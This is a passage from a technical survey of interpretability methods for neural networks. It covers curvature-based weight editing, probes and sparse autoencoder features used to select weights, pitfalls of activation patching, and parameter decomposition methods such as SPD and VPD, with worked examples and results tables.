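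The case for curvature over singular values is weaker. In the 7-billion-weight model, an SVD edit to a single layer did about as well as K-FAC. The difference was clearer in a 1-billion-weight model, which still reproduced 28 percent of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 40 percent after the SVD edit. K-FAC also did better in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels. Both edits cut the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 82 to 3.5 percent, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent with K-FAC and only to 67.8 percent with SVD.

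Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD works because a matrix's main singular vectors line up with the main directions of its inputs, but they did not test this. *Small Singular Values Matter* offers some support, reporting considerable overlap between singular vectors and the eigenvectors of the activation covariance wherever a matrix differs from a random one.

The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

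| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent on a harder set of mathematics questions, but stayed at about 26 percent on computer science questions from the same benchmark. Accuracy on facts fell most for the least common relations, such as the name of a company's chief executive, where it dropped by 78 percent. It barely changed for the most common relations.

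These results show that arithmetic and factual recall depend on directions that most text doesn't use. The model may have memorised its arithmetic, but a precise general method for adding numbers could also use such directions, and Merullo and colleagues say they can't distinguish the two explanations. They also don't claim to have erased the memorised text, which may well reappear after further training.

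### The cost of leaving out curvature between layers

K-FAC uses a separate $A$ and $G$ for each matrix and ignores curvature between matrices. Merullo and colleagues edited six matrices at once, but ranked the directions within each matrix as if the other five were fixed. Only their tests of the edited model took interactions between the matrices into account.

*Better Hessians Matter* measures what each simplification costs in a different use of curvature. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were missing. For a measurement $m$ of the model's behaviour and a training example with loss $\ell$, the estimate is proportional to

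$$\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell .$$

The researchers trained small networks on 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits. To find the true effects, they retrained each network about 5,000 times on random halves of the data. They then replaced the exact Hessian with simpler and simpler versions, and recorded how much each step added to the curvature error and worsened the influence estimates. The table gives each step's share of the total for a network with eight hidden layers.

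| Simplification | Error, after 10 epochs | Error, after 1,000 epochs | Lost accuracy of influence, after 10 epochs | Lost accuracy of influence, after 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the network's own second derivatives | 4% | 0% | 72% | 5% |
| Ignore curvature between layers | 7% | 8% | 13% | 47% |
| Use K-FAC's eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | 30% | 51% | −2% | 9% |
| Use K-FAC's curvatures as well | 60% | 41% | 18% | 39% |

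In the fully trained network, ignoring the curvature between layers caused only 8 percent of the error but 47 percent of the damage to the influence estimates. A small numerical error can therefore matter a lot for some purposes. The total damage was smaller than earlier in training, because all the methods' estimates had become more similar. The shares also depend on the order of the steps. After 100 epochs of training, ignoring curvature between layers caused 7 percent of the error in a network with one hidden layer and 13 percent in a network with eight, so the omission may matter more in a transformer with dozens of layers. But no one has repeated the experiment on transformers.

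In *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) measured how strongly pairs of layers interact. They took second derivatives with respect to the layers' outputs, then divided the size of the block for two layers by the geometric mean of the sizes of the two layers' own blocks. A value near 1 means the interaction is about as large as the curvature within each layer.

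In a plain 12-layer image classifier before training, this ratio fell to 0.24 for the most distant layers. It fell more slowly in networks with skip connections, which resemble a transformer's residual stream, but those networks also lacked the plain ones' normalisation step. In a six-layer classifier with 512 neurons per layer, the average ratio for layers on opposite sides of the middle was 0.77 before training and 0.88 after it. Distant layers can therefore stay strongly coupled. However, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh warn that second derivatives for outputs do not limit the weight blocks that K-FAC leaves out, which also depend on each layer's inputs and contain additional terms. Granziol and Juarev's comparison remains the more direct evidence. It found that full and within-layer curvature in a language model agreed poorly for random directions.

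K-FAC also separates matrices that belong to the same head. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact Hessian of a complete transformer block and bounds the size of each part. The bounds for the curvature between the query and key matrices, and for the curvature of each matrix alone, all grow with the sixth power of the size of the input. These are upper limits, so the real interaction could be much smaller, but they give no reason to expect that it is.

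In a toy attention model with 785 weights, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh found that the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for the usual loss is the Fisher information, captured less than 2 percent of the interaction between queries and keys. But the model still made large errors on its task, and the part that the matrix omits shrinks to zero as a model's errors do. The matrix may therefore omit less in a well-trained model.

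The argument that such interactions shrink as the number of possible outputs grows is easiest to see in a linear model. Let the scores for $C$ classes be $z = Wx$, let $w_i$ be the row of $W$ that produces the score for class $i$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of that class. With the usual loss, the curvature blocks are

$$H_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\,xx^\top\big], \qquad H_{ij} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i p_j\, xx^\top\big] \quad (i \ne j).$$

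If the model initially gives every class a probability of $1/C$, the block for two different rows is $1/(C-1)$ times the size of the block for one row. This ratio is 0.11 for ten classes and 0.00002 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025), prove that this ratio goes to zero as the number of classes $C$ grows in randomly initialised linear models and networks with one hidden layer, for both squared error and the usual loss. In their experiments, the pattern became clearer as they added classes. But the blocks in those experiments lie within one layer, each belonging to a single output or hidden neuron, whereas K-FAC omits the blocks between layers.

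Small off-diagonal blocks can also add up. In the linear model with 50,000 classes, each row's interactions with all the other rows are together as large as the row's own curvature. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the true curvature in that direction is zero. A researcher who kept only the diagonal blocks would calculate a positive curvature and wrongly conclude that the change mattered.

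## Using probes and detected features to select weights

Probes and SAEs let a researcher start from a property, such as which brackets in a text are still open, find the directions in the residual stream that represent it, and then look for the weights that act on those directions. With singular vectors and curvature, the researcher finds the directions first and has to work out afterwards what they mean.

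The researcher first finds directions in activation space with a probe, an SAE or a method that divides the space into subspaces without labels, then checks that changing the activations along those directions changes the predictions. Multiplying the directions by the weight matrices shows which neurons and heads read or write them. The researcher then measures or edits only those weights, for example by varying $A$ in $W + AQ^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are the chosen directions.

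### Reading and writing a direction

Suppose that a probe finds a property along the unit vector $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and that a neuron has input weights $w = (3, 4, 5)$. The neuron reads the property with strength

$$w^\top p = 3(0.6) + 4(0.8) + 5(0) = 5 .$$

The squared length of $w$ is 50, and its component along the probe direction has squared length $5^2 = 25$, so half of the neuron's squared weight lies along that direction. The weights split into $(3,4,0)$, which reads the property, and $(0,0,5)$, which does not. Subtracting $(3,4,0)$ from $w$ would make the neuron insensitive to the property.

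A random direction in three dimensions accounts for a third of a neuron's squared weight on average, so a half is unremarkable here. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions the average is about 0.02 percent, so a neuron with 1 percent of its squared weight along $p$ would stand out.

For a whole MLP, $W_{in}\,p$ gives how strongly each neuron reads the direction, and $p^\top W_{out}$ gives how strongly each neuron writes it. For a head, $W_O W_V\, p$ is what the head writes when it attends to a position where the property is present. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so any learned scale factors must first be multiplied into the matrix.

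A probe direction is better for selecting the weights that read a feature than the weights that write it. Suppose a model writes one feature along $(1,0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and both can be active at once. A probe that recovers the first without interference from the second must be at right angles to the second, so it points along $(1, -0.75)$. A neuron that responds only to the first feature has input weights along the same line, but a head that writes the feature has outputs along $(1,0)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the probe direction.

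Removing the probe direction from the activations turns the first feature, $(1,0)$, into $(0.36, 0.48)$ instead of deleting it. Later layers would read the result as the second feature at a strength of 0.6.

### Board states in Othello models

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be right 52.95 percent of the time.

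The choice of labels affected how well linear probes worked on Othello-GPT. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes reached high accuracy by layer 4. Adding a square's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream also changed which moves the model predicted as legal, which is evidence that the model uses these directions.

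*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe for black, white and empty had an accuracy of 74.5 percent, above the 53 percent baseline. A linear classifier that received only the positions of the placed discs, with no information about flips, scored 76 percent. With the relative labels, the probe scored 98.6 percent and the classifier 80 percent. A researcher who selected weights with the black and white directions would therefore have learned about disc placement rather than the state of the game.

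Once there are directions for every square, multiplying them by a neuron's input weights shows which board pattern activates the neuron. A move is legal if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own. A neuron activated by "empty" on one square, "yours" on the next and "mine" on the one after that would therefore respond to a legal move.

This account could be incomplete if the model kept a second copy of the board along other directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test for this. The researchers removed the two probe directions for each square from the activations at the end of layer 5 and trained the probes again. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, which they took as proof that the representation is unique. That final accuracy is oddly low, since a probe that always guessed "empty" should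 do better. The scoring may have weighted the three classes equally. The test would have missed a copy that only a nonlinear probe could find.

Finding the board state in an Othello model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a one-layer network encodes the board linearly, but only deeper networks use this encoding to choose their moves.

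### Decodable but unused information

The bracket task that Ji and colleagues gave to Pythia-1B is an even clearer example. Before the model was trained, a linear probe at layer 2 accounted for 86.4 percent of the variation in current nesting depth ($R^2 = 0.864$). The weights were random and the model could not predict brackets, so the depth was present but unused. The probe probably worked because a head with random weights roughly averages the preceding tokens, and depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. In contrast, the $R^2$ for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket rose from 0.034 to 0.684 over training.

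To learn what the trained model uses, Ji and colleagues studied a different variable, the list of brackets still open. They fitted a 24-dimensional subspace to it, with four dimensions for each of six places in the list. One dimension records whether the place is occupied, and the other three distinguish the four types of bracket. Removing this subspace from the outputs of five MLPs and three heads in the early layers reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

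The drop is large enough to show that the model depends on the subspace, but random subspaces are an easy comparison. Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so a random 24-dimensional subspace contains on average about 1.2 percent of the variation in the activations. The fitted bracket code alone accounts for 8.1 percent at layer 5. A control subspace with the same amount of variation but unrelated content would have been a harder test.

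A subspace fitted on one kind of text may also fit another kind badly. Ji and colleagues identified three further directions that distinguish the four possible closing brackets. Removing them from the components that write the answer lowered accuracy from 60.1 to 34.1 percent on artificial strings, but only from 83.6 to 76.8 percent on brackets in natural text. Weights selected with those directions would probably explain less about how the model handles natural text.

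### SAE features and the weights next to them

An SAE already has separate vectors for reading and writing. Its encoder vector $e$ determines when a feature is active, and its decoder vector $d$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply these two vectors by the neighbouring weights of the language model:

$$e^\top W_E, \qquad W_U\, d, \qquad W_Q\, d, \qquad W_K\, d .$$

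Calculating these products requires no text. The first product scores every token by how strongly its embedding activates the feature. The second gives the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The last two use the next layer's query and key matrices. The query product shows how the feature affects where a position attends, and the key product shows how it affects the attention that position receives.

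Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. About 24 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B met all three conditions. Those percentages depend on the thresholds, which they set at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma, semantic features were common in the first and last layers and rarer in the middle. This pattern hardly changed when they moved the thresholds.

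In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the two token scores differed. Features in the early layers matched input tokens and almost no output tokens. By the final layer, more than half matched output tokens. A researcher who checked only output tokens would have concluded that the early features had no meaning.

To test the readings, Liu and Deng took 100 semantic features per layer and removed each one on the text that activated it most. They measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed, and compared this with the change from removing a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same place. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. Part of this effect is expected, because removing a vector that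 points towards a token's unembedding directly lowers that token's score. But the test also shows that later layers seldom cancel the effect.

Experiments also supported the attention readings. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features predicted to give at least 95 percent of a head's attention to ten other features. Removing one of the features they found changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature, depending on the layer and model. In Gemma-2, the number of such features rose and fell every two layers, matching the model's alternation between local and full attention. But their formula has no term for rotary position encoding, and it divides attention among all the features in the dictionary at once, which never happens on real text.

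A transcoder suits this kind of analysis better than an SAE. It is a sparse substitute for an MLP, trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, each feature has an encoder vector that sets its strength and a decoder vector that it adds to the output, so it describes a step of computation, not just a state.

WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, uses transcoders to describe features without a dataset or a second language model. It first finds tokens whose embeddings match a feature's encoder vector unusually well. It then looks for features in earlier layers whose decoder vectors match the same encoder vector, and adds their tokens to the list. Finally, it runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature. This step removes strong connections that have no effect in practice.

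WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. For these features, its descriptions predicted which new texts would activate the feature about as well as activation-based descriptions did, or better, but they were worse at predicting which texts would not. The remaining features depend on context, and single tokens cannot describe them. Activation-based methods also described those features poorly.

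### Features that need several directions

An SAE gives each feature one direction, but some properties appear to need more than one. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) studied how Mistral-7B represents the months, which form a ring in activation space. A standard SAE spread the months over at least 12 features, each covering part of the ring. In an autoencoder whose units were small subspaces instead of single directions, two units accounted for most of the representation of the months.

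They also proved that such splitting is unavoidable. If only one feature can be active at a time, the number of directions needed to cover a ring grows at least in inverse proportion to the allowed error, while two directions used together can cover it exactly. A researcher who selects weights with one SAE feature could therefore find the neurons for March and miss those for September, but would find both with a two-column $Q$ that spans the ring. In a comparison on GPT-2, however, the subspace version reconstructed the activations less accurately.

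Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole space into subspaces without choosing a property first. They assume that some features exclude one another (for example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a") and that a model stores such a group together. Their method learns a rotation of the activations and cuts the rotated space into blocks of coordinates. It adjusts the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block. If a block mixes two unrelated groups, its points spread over all the combinations of their features, so the neighbours are farther apart. The method merges blocks that remain strongly dependent on each other.

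Huang and Hahn tested this on circuits in GPT-2 small that earlier work had explained. They changed one piece of information at a time, such as the previous token, and measured whether its effect came mainly through one subspace. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (completely concentrated), the average was 0.71. The best of five alternative divisions scored 0.56 and a random one scored 0.21. Huang and Hahn suggest using the weights to work out which of these subspaces each head reads from and writes to, which would give a circuit that does not depend on the input.

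### Signals that steer attention

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take the directions from the attention weights themselves and use activations to decide which ones matter. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends from position $i$ to position $j$. The singular value decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ splits the attention score into

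$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j) .$$

For models with rotary encoding, they apply the rotation to the token vectors, so that each head keeps a single matrix.

The vector $x_i$ is a sum of outputs from earlier heads and MLPs. A candidate signal is one such output $o$ projected onto one singular direction, $u_k u_k^\top o$. ACC++ estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then removes signals one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation for why the head attends to that position. ACC++ does the same for the other side, $x_j$, then repeats the process for the heads that sent the signals.

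Computing the effect on the attention weight, after the softmax, produces much smaller circuits than an earlier version that used the raw scores. The average circuit in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 7,086 connections to 215 on sentences such as "When Ana and Ben met, Ben gave a book to", where the model should answer "Ana". Most signals used only one singular direction.

Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and tested whether the description matched those texts more often than random ones. By this measure, 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. This is a low standard, since a vague description can pass if it does better than chance.

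The signals can show that the same components work differently in different cases, which a list of the heads involved would not reveal. One head in GPT-2 copies the correct name to the end of the sentence, whether that name comes first or second. If the correct name is second, the head receives a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". If it is first, that signal doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. However, ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, so its circuits stop at MLPs.

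### Editing MLP weights with SAE features

If an SAE feature represents a concept, removing the feature from the weights should remove the model's knowledge of that concept. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) tried this with the PISCES method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed vector of weights in $W_{out}$, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can therefore be applied to the vectors themselves.

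PISCES lists the tokens that each SAE feature makes more or less likely and selects features whose lists are dominated by the concept, such as Harry Potter. A person then checks the selection. The method measures how strongly each neuron's output vector contains the chosen features. It edits only the vectors whose strength is above a set fraction of the maximum, because rewriting a vector through the SAE introduces small errors. In each selected vector, it replaces the feature's strength with a negative number. For example, if the strongest neuron has a strength of 3 and another has 2, a typical edit would change the 2 to $-3$, so that the neuron suppresses the concept.

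The table compares PISCES on Gemma-2-2B with two methods that edit individual facts, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and two that fine-tune the model to forget, ELM and RMU. All values are percentages of the original model's score.

| Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
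| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |

PISCES erased about as much knowledge as the best alternatives, given error margins of four to five points, but did less damage to knowledge of similar subjects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that the erased knowledge was harder to restore by further training. That matters because a negative strength could hide knowledge without removing it.

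*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a later comparison on eight concepts, was less favourable to PISCES. It reports that on Gemma, accuracy on open questions about the erased concept was 6.5 percent after PISCES, 8.2 percent after RMU and 2.5 percent after CRISP, a newer method. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy after the three methods differed by less than a percentage point. The evidence that selecting weights with features makes erasure precise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes erasure thorough, and the approach depends on the SAE having a clean feature for the concept.

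### How tightly a feature constrains the weights

A detected feature can also define what to measure. Feature-targeted LLC estimation measures how tightly one feature constrains the weights that compute it. It treats the feature's value as the model's output and the squared change in that value as the loss, then estimates the LLC by sampling. A feature that requires a precise computation should have a high LLC.

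In 2024, two researchers compared 500 SAE features with 500 random directions in the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Their measurement averaged 60.67 for the features and 21.90 for the random directions, and a single cut-off separated the two groups with an error rate of 0.4 percent. A second version of the measurement used the feature's effect on the model's predictions instead of its value. It separated the groups less well, with means of 52.74 and 47.80 and an error rate of 8.5 percent.

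Other researchers objected that random directions are a weak baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses these high-variance directions. Sums of several SAE features, or directions from one real activation to another, would be fairer controls. Without them, the large gap might show only that SAE features lie along directions in which activations vary a lot.

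It also wasn't clear in advance which group should score higher. A random direction mixes many features, so it could have depended on all the weights behind them and been more tightly constrained than any single feature. The researchers also chose the sampling settings for the estimates by hand, and a simpler test did nearly as well. On the 16 texts where a direction was strongest, this test replaced the direction's value with its average, and it separated the groups with an error rate of 1 percent.

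### Features of the activations or of the model

Critics of activation-based methods doubt that SAEs find the directions the model computes with, and they give two examples of how the search for these directions can go wrong.

Suppose a layer represents colour along some directions and shape along others, and later layers read the two separately. An SAE could describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". If its dictionary instead contains "blue square", "blue circle", "red square" and "red circle", it needs only one, and training rewards using fewer active features. A researcher who selected weights with the "blue square" feature would find some neurons that respond to blue and others that respond to squares, and would wrongly treat them as one group.

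An MLP can also produce directions that serve no purpose. If ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, the next layer needs only one weighted sum of their activations. The other nine directions also vary with the input, and training an SAE on the activations can't reveal that the model doesn't use them.

Examining the weights can correct some of these mistakes. A neuron that reads "blue square" and "blue circle" with equal strength, and neither red feature, evidently responds to colour. In the second example, $W_{out}$ shows which sum the model uses, although this is harder to see when thousands of such computations overlap. Training on more than one point in the network, as transcoders do, also helps. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be written as a form of parameter decomposition, so the two approaches are more similar than they appear.

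But if we analysed only the weights and ignored activations, we might learn how a classifier separates group A from group B without learning what A and B are.

### When patching a subspace misleads

The second step of the procedure, checking by intervention, can also go wrong. The usual intervention is activation patching, which copies part of the model's state from its run on one input into its run on another. If patching a direction changes the prediction, researchers usually conclude that the model uses that direction.

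*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives a counterexample with three hidden units. With suitable weights, an input $x$ produces the activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third unit alone produces the output.

Patching the direction $(1,1,0)$ from the input 3 into a run on the input 1 changes the activations from $(1,0,1)$ to $(2,1,1)$ and the output from 1 to 3, exactly as if the input had been 3. The direction seems to carry $x$, but the patch works only because it activates the second unit, a pathway that is dormant on every real input. The opposite test, which patches everything except this direction, is also misleading, because it gives $(2,-1,3)$ and leaves the output at 1.

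A simple check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch the rest. Here only the second unit remains, and patching it changes nothing because it is zero on both inputs. Another check is to compare how much the activations vary along the two parts on real data, since they will hardly vary along a dormant part.

How often this happens in real models is disputed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues reject the dormant-pathway interpretation of one language-model case. They also offer a more general account of why learned directions can have suspiciously large effects. Let $\Delta$ be a small change in the state and $g$ the gradient of the output. Patching the whole state changes the output by $g^\top \Delta$, and patching a unit direction $v$ changes it by $(g^\top v)(v^\top \Delta)$. The effects of a full set of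 perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

If $\Delta = (1,1)$ and $g = (2,-1)$, for example, patching both coordinates changes the output by 1. Patching the first alone changes it by 2, and patching the second alone changes it by $-1$. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

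$$\tfrac12\big(g^\top\Delta + \|g\|\,\|\Delta\|\big),$$

which is about 2.08 here. The formula also shows that a direction can have a large effect where the whole state has none, when $g$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to learn a subspace, often finds such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the final state of a small Qwen model on movie reviews, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Patching along the direction DAS had learned had three times that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective to match the effect of patching the whole state, and the same happened across 14 models. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside that of any learned subspace.

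That comparison would not reveal the problem in the three-unit example, where patching the misleading direction changes the output from 1 to 3, just as patching the whole state does. Measuring how strongly the weights write to and read from the direction would not reveal it either. Both strengths are well above zero, because the input weights write to $(1,1,0)$ through the first unit and the output weights read from it through the second. The problem is visible only when each unit is checked separately, since no single unit along that direction has both an input and an output. Researchers can check the neurons of an MLP this way, but the residual stream has no natural units to check because its axes are arbitrary.

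## Learning the parts by decomposing the weights

SVD finds directions using the weights alone, while probes and SAEs find them in the activations. Parameter decomposition uses both weights and activations. A researcher trains a set of pieces that add up to the model's weights, adjusting them until the model needs only a few on any one input. The pieces don't have to be at right angles and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a property such as "open bracket" in advance.

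### Requirements for a good decomposition

Most versions split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents,

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads its input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is the remainder. Without the rule that directions must be orthogonal, the matrix with rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, which SVD handled badly, can split into its two real mechanisms. But it can also split in infinitely many other ways, so the training has to favour some over others. Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

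- Faithfulness: the subcomponents add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few subcomponents as possible matter on any one input.
- Simplicity: each subcomponent does as little as possible.
- Safe removal: the subcomponents that don't matter on an input can disappear, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the prediction.

Including the remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty on the size of $\Delta$ keeps it from absorbing the whole matrix.

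For minimality, the researchers train a second network alongside the subcomponents. At every token position it gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. They then run the language model with each subcomponent multiplied by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c , \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is always kept in full. If the importance is 0.3, the mask can take any value from 0.3 to 1, depending on $r_c$. The remainder always has an importance of zero. Training penalises both the total importance and the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's. Lowering a subcomponent's importance therefore helps only where removing the subcomponent barely changes the prediction.

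A small example shows why the output must stay the same whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional input unchanged, and the input is always one of the unit vectors $d_1, d_2, d_3$, 120 degrees apart. The matrix has no separate machinery for the three inputs, but it can still be split into one subcomponent $d_k d_k^\top$ for each input and a remainder of minus one half times the identity matrix. On the input $d_1$, the output is correct when only the first subcomponent is kept and when everything is kept, so this decomposition would pass a test of those two cases. It fails when only the remainder is removed, because the output is then 1.5 times its correct length.

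A rank-one piece can also contain more than one mechanism. Suppose two mechanisms write along the same direction $u$ but read along different directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the model uses each on a quarter of the tokens, never both at once. Their sum $u(v_1+v_2)^\top$ is still rank one. Merging them doesn't change the total importance, since one subcomponent that matters on half the tokens counts the same as two that each matter on a quarter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty that multiplies a subcomponent's average importance by $\log_2(1+n_c)$, where $n_c$ is the number of tokens in the batch on which it matters. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, this penalty is 4.48 for the merged subcomponent and 3.99 in total for the two separate ones.

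Researchers developed these methods over about fifteen months. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which each component spanned the whole model. A hundred components took a hundred times as much memory as the model, which limited the method to toy networks. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) proposed local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which looks for low-rank directions in weight space such that a few are enough to rebuild the gradient on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, introduced rank-one subcomponents and random masks, also using toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) then used SPD to find induction heads in a toy transformer and to decompose one layer of GPT-2 small.

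### Adversarial ablation

SPD draws the numbers $r_c$ at random, so it can miss serious faults. Suppose that 200 subcomponents have zero importance on some input, and that half of them raise one token's score by 0.1 while the other half lower it by 0.1. In the full model these effects cancel. Random masks shrink each effect by a random amount, which typically shifts the score by about 0.4. Removing only the subcomponents that lower the score would raise it by 10.

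Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses both random masks and masks chosen to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. At each training step, gradient ascent adjusts the $r_c$ to increase the KL divergence, and ordinary training then adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce it. Three ascent steps per training step are enough because the $r_c$ carry over from one batch to the next. When the researchers trained without adversarial masks, they could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

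Requiring complete robustness would rule out some good decompositions. Under superposition, the 200 small effects might be harmless interference from mechanisms that the model isn't using, and a mask tailored to a single token could always add them up. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the same $r_c$ to apply to every text in a batch. This is also closer to how someone would use the decomposition. For example, a researcher who removes a model's knowledge of biology makes one edit and wants the model to behave the same as before on all other text.

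### A complete decomposition of a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their 67-million-weight model, leaving out the embedding matrix. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token position. The average per layer ranged from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last.

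The importance network is much larger than the model it helps to explain. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, compared with 28 million in the decomposed matrices. It also receives the whole text, including tokens after the current position, so the language model could not compute these importances as it processes the text.

The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model when the remainder is left out. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

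| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Running the model on about 2 percent of its subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, to its level an eighth of the way through training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10 percent of the way, for a version of GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE with 16 million features. The models are too different for a close comparison.

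Robustness to adversarial masks was limited. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the worst masks made the model confidently wrong. Some combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore have a large effect on the model's output.

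To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLPs with each method's reconstruction and measured the increase in loss. For the same number of active pieces, VPD caused a smaller increase than transcoders trained the usual way, to match each MLP's output. This held for three ways of counting active pieces. The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the model's final predictions, as VPD is.

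A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that the transcoders in earlier layers have already altered. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders on each kind of input, then tested all of them on both.

| Method | Increase in loss, tested as trained | Increase in loss, tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
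| Transcoders trained on altered activations | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

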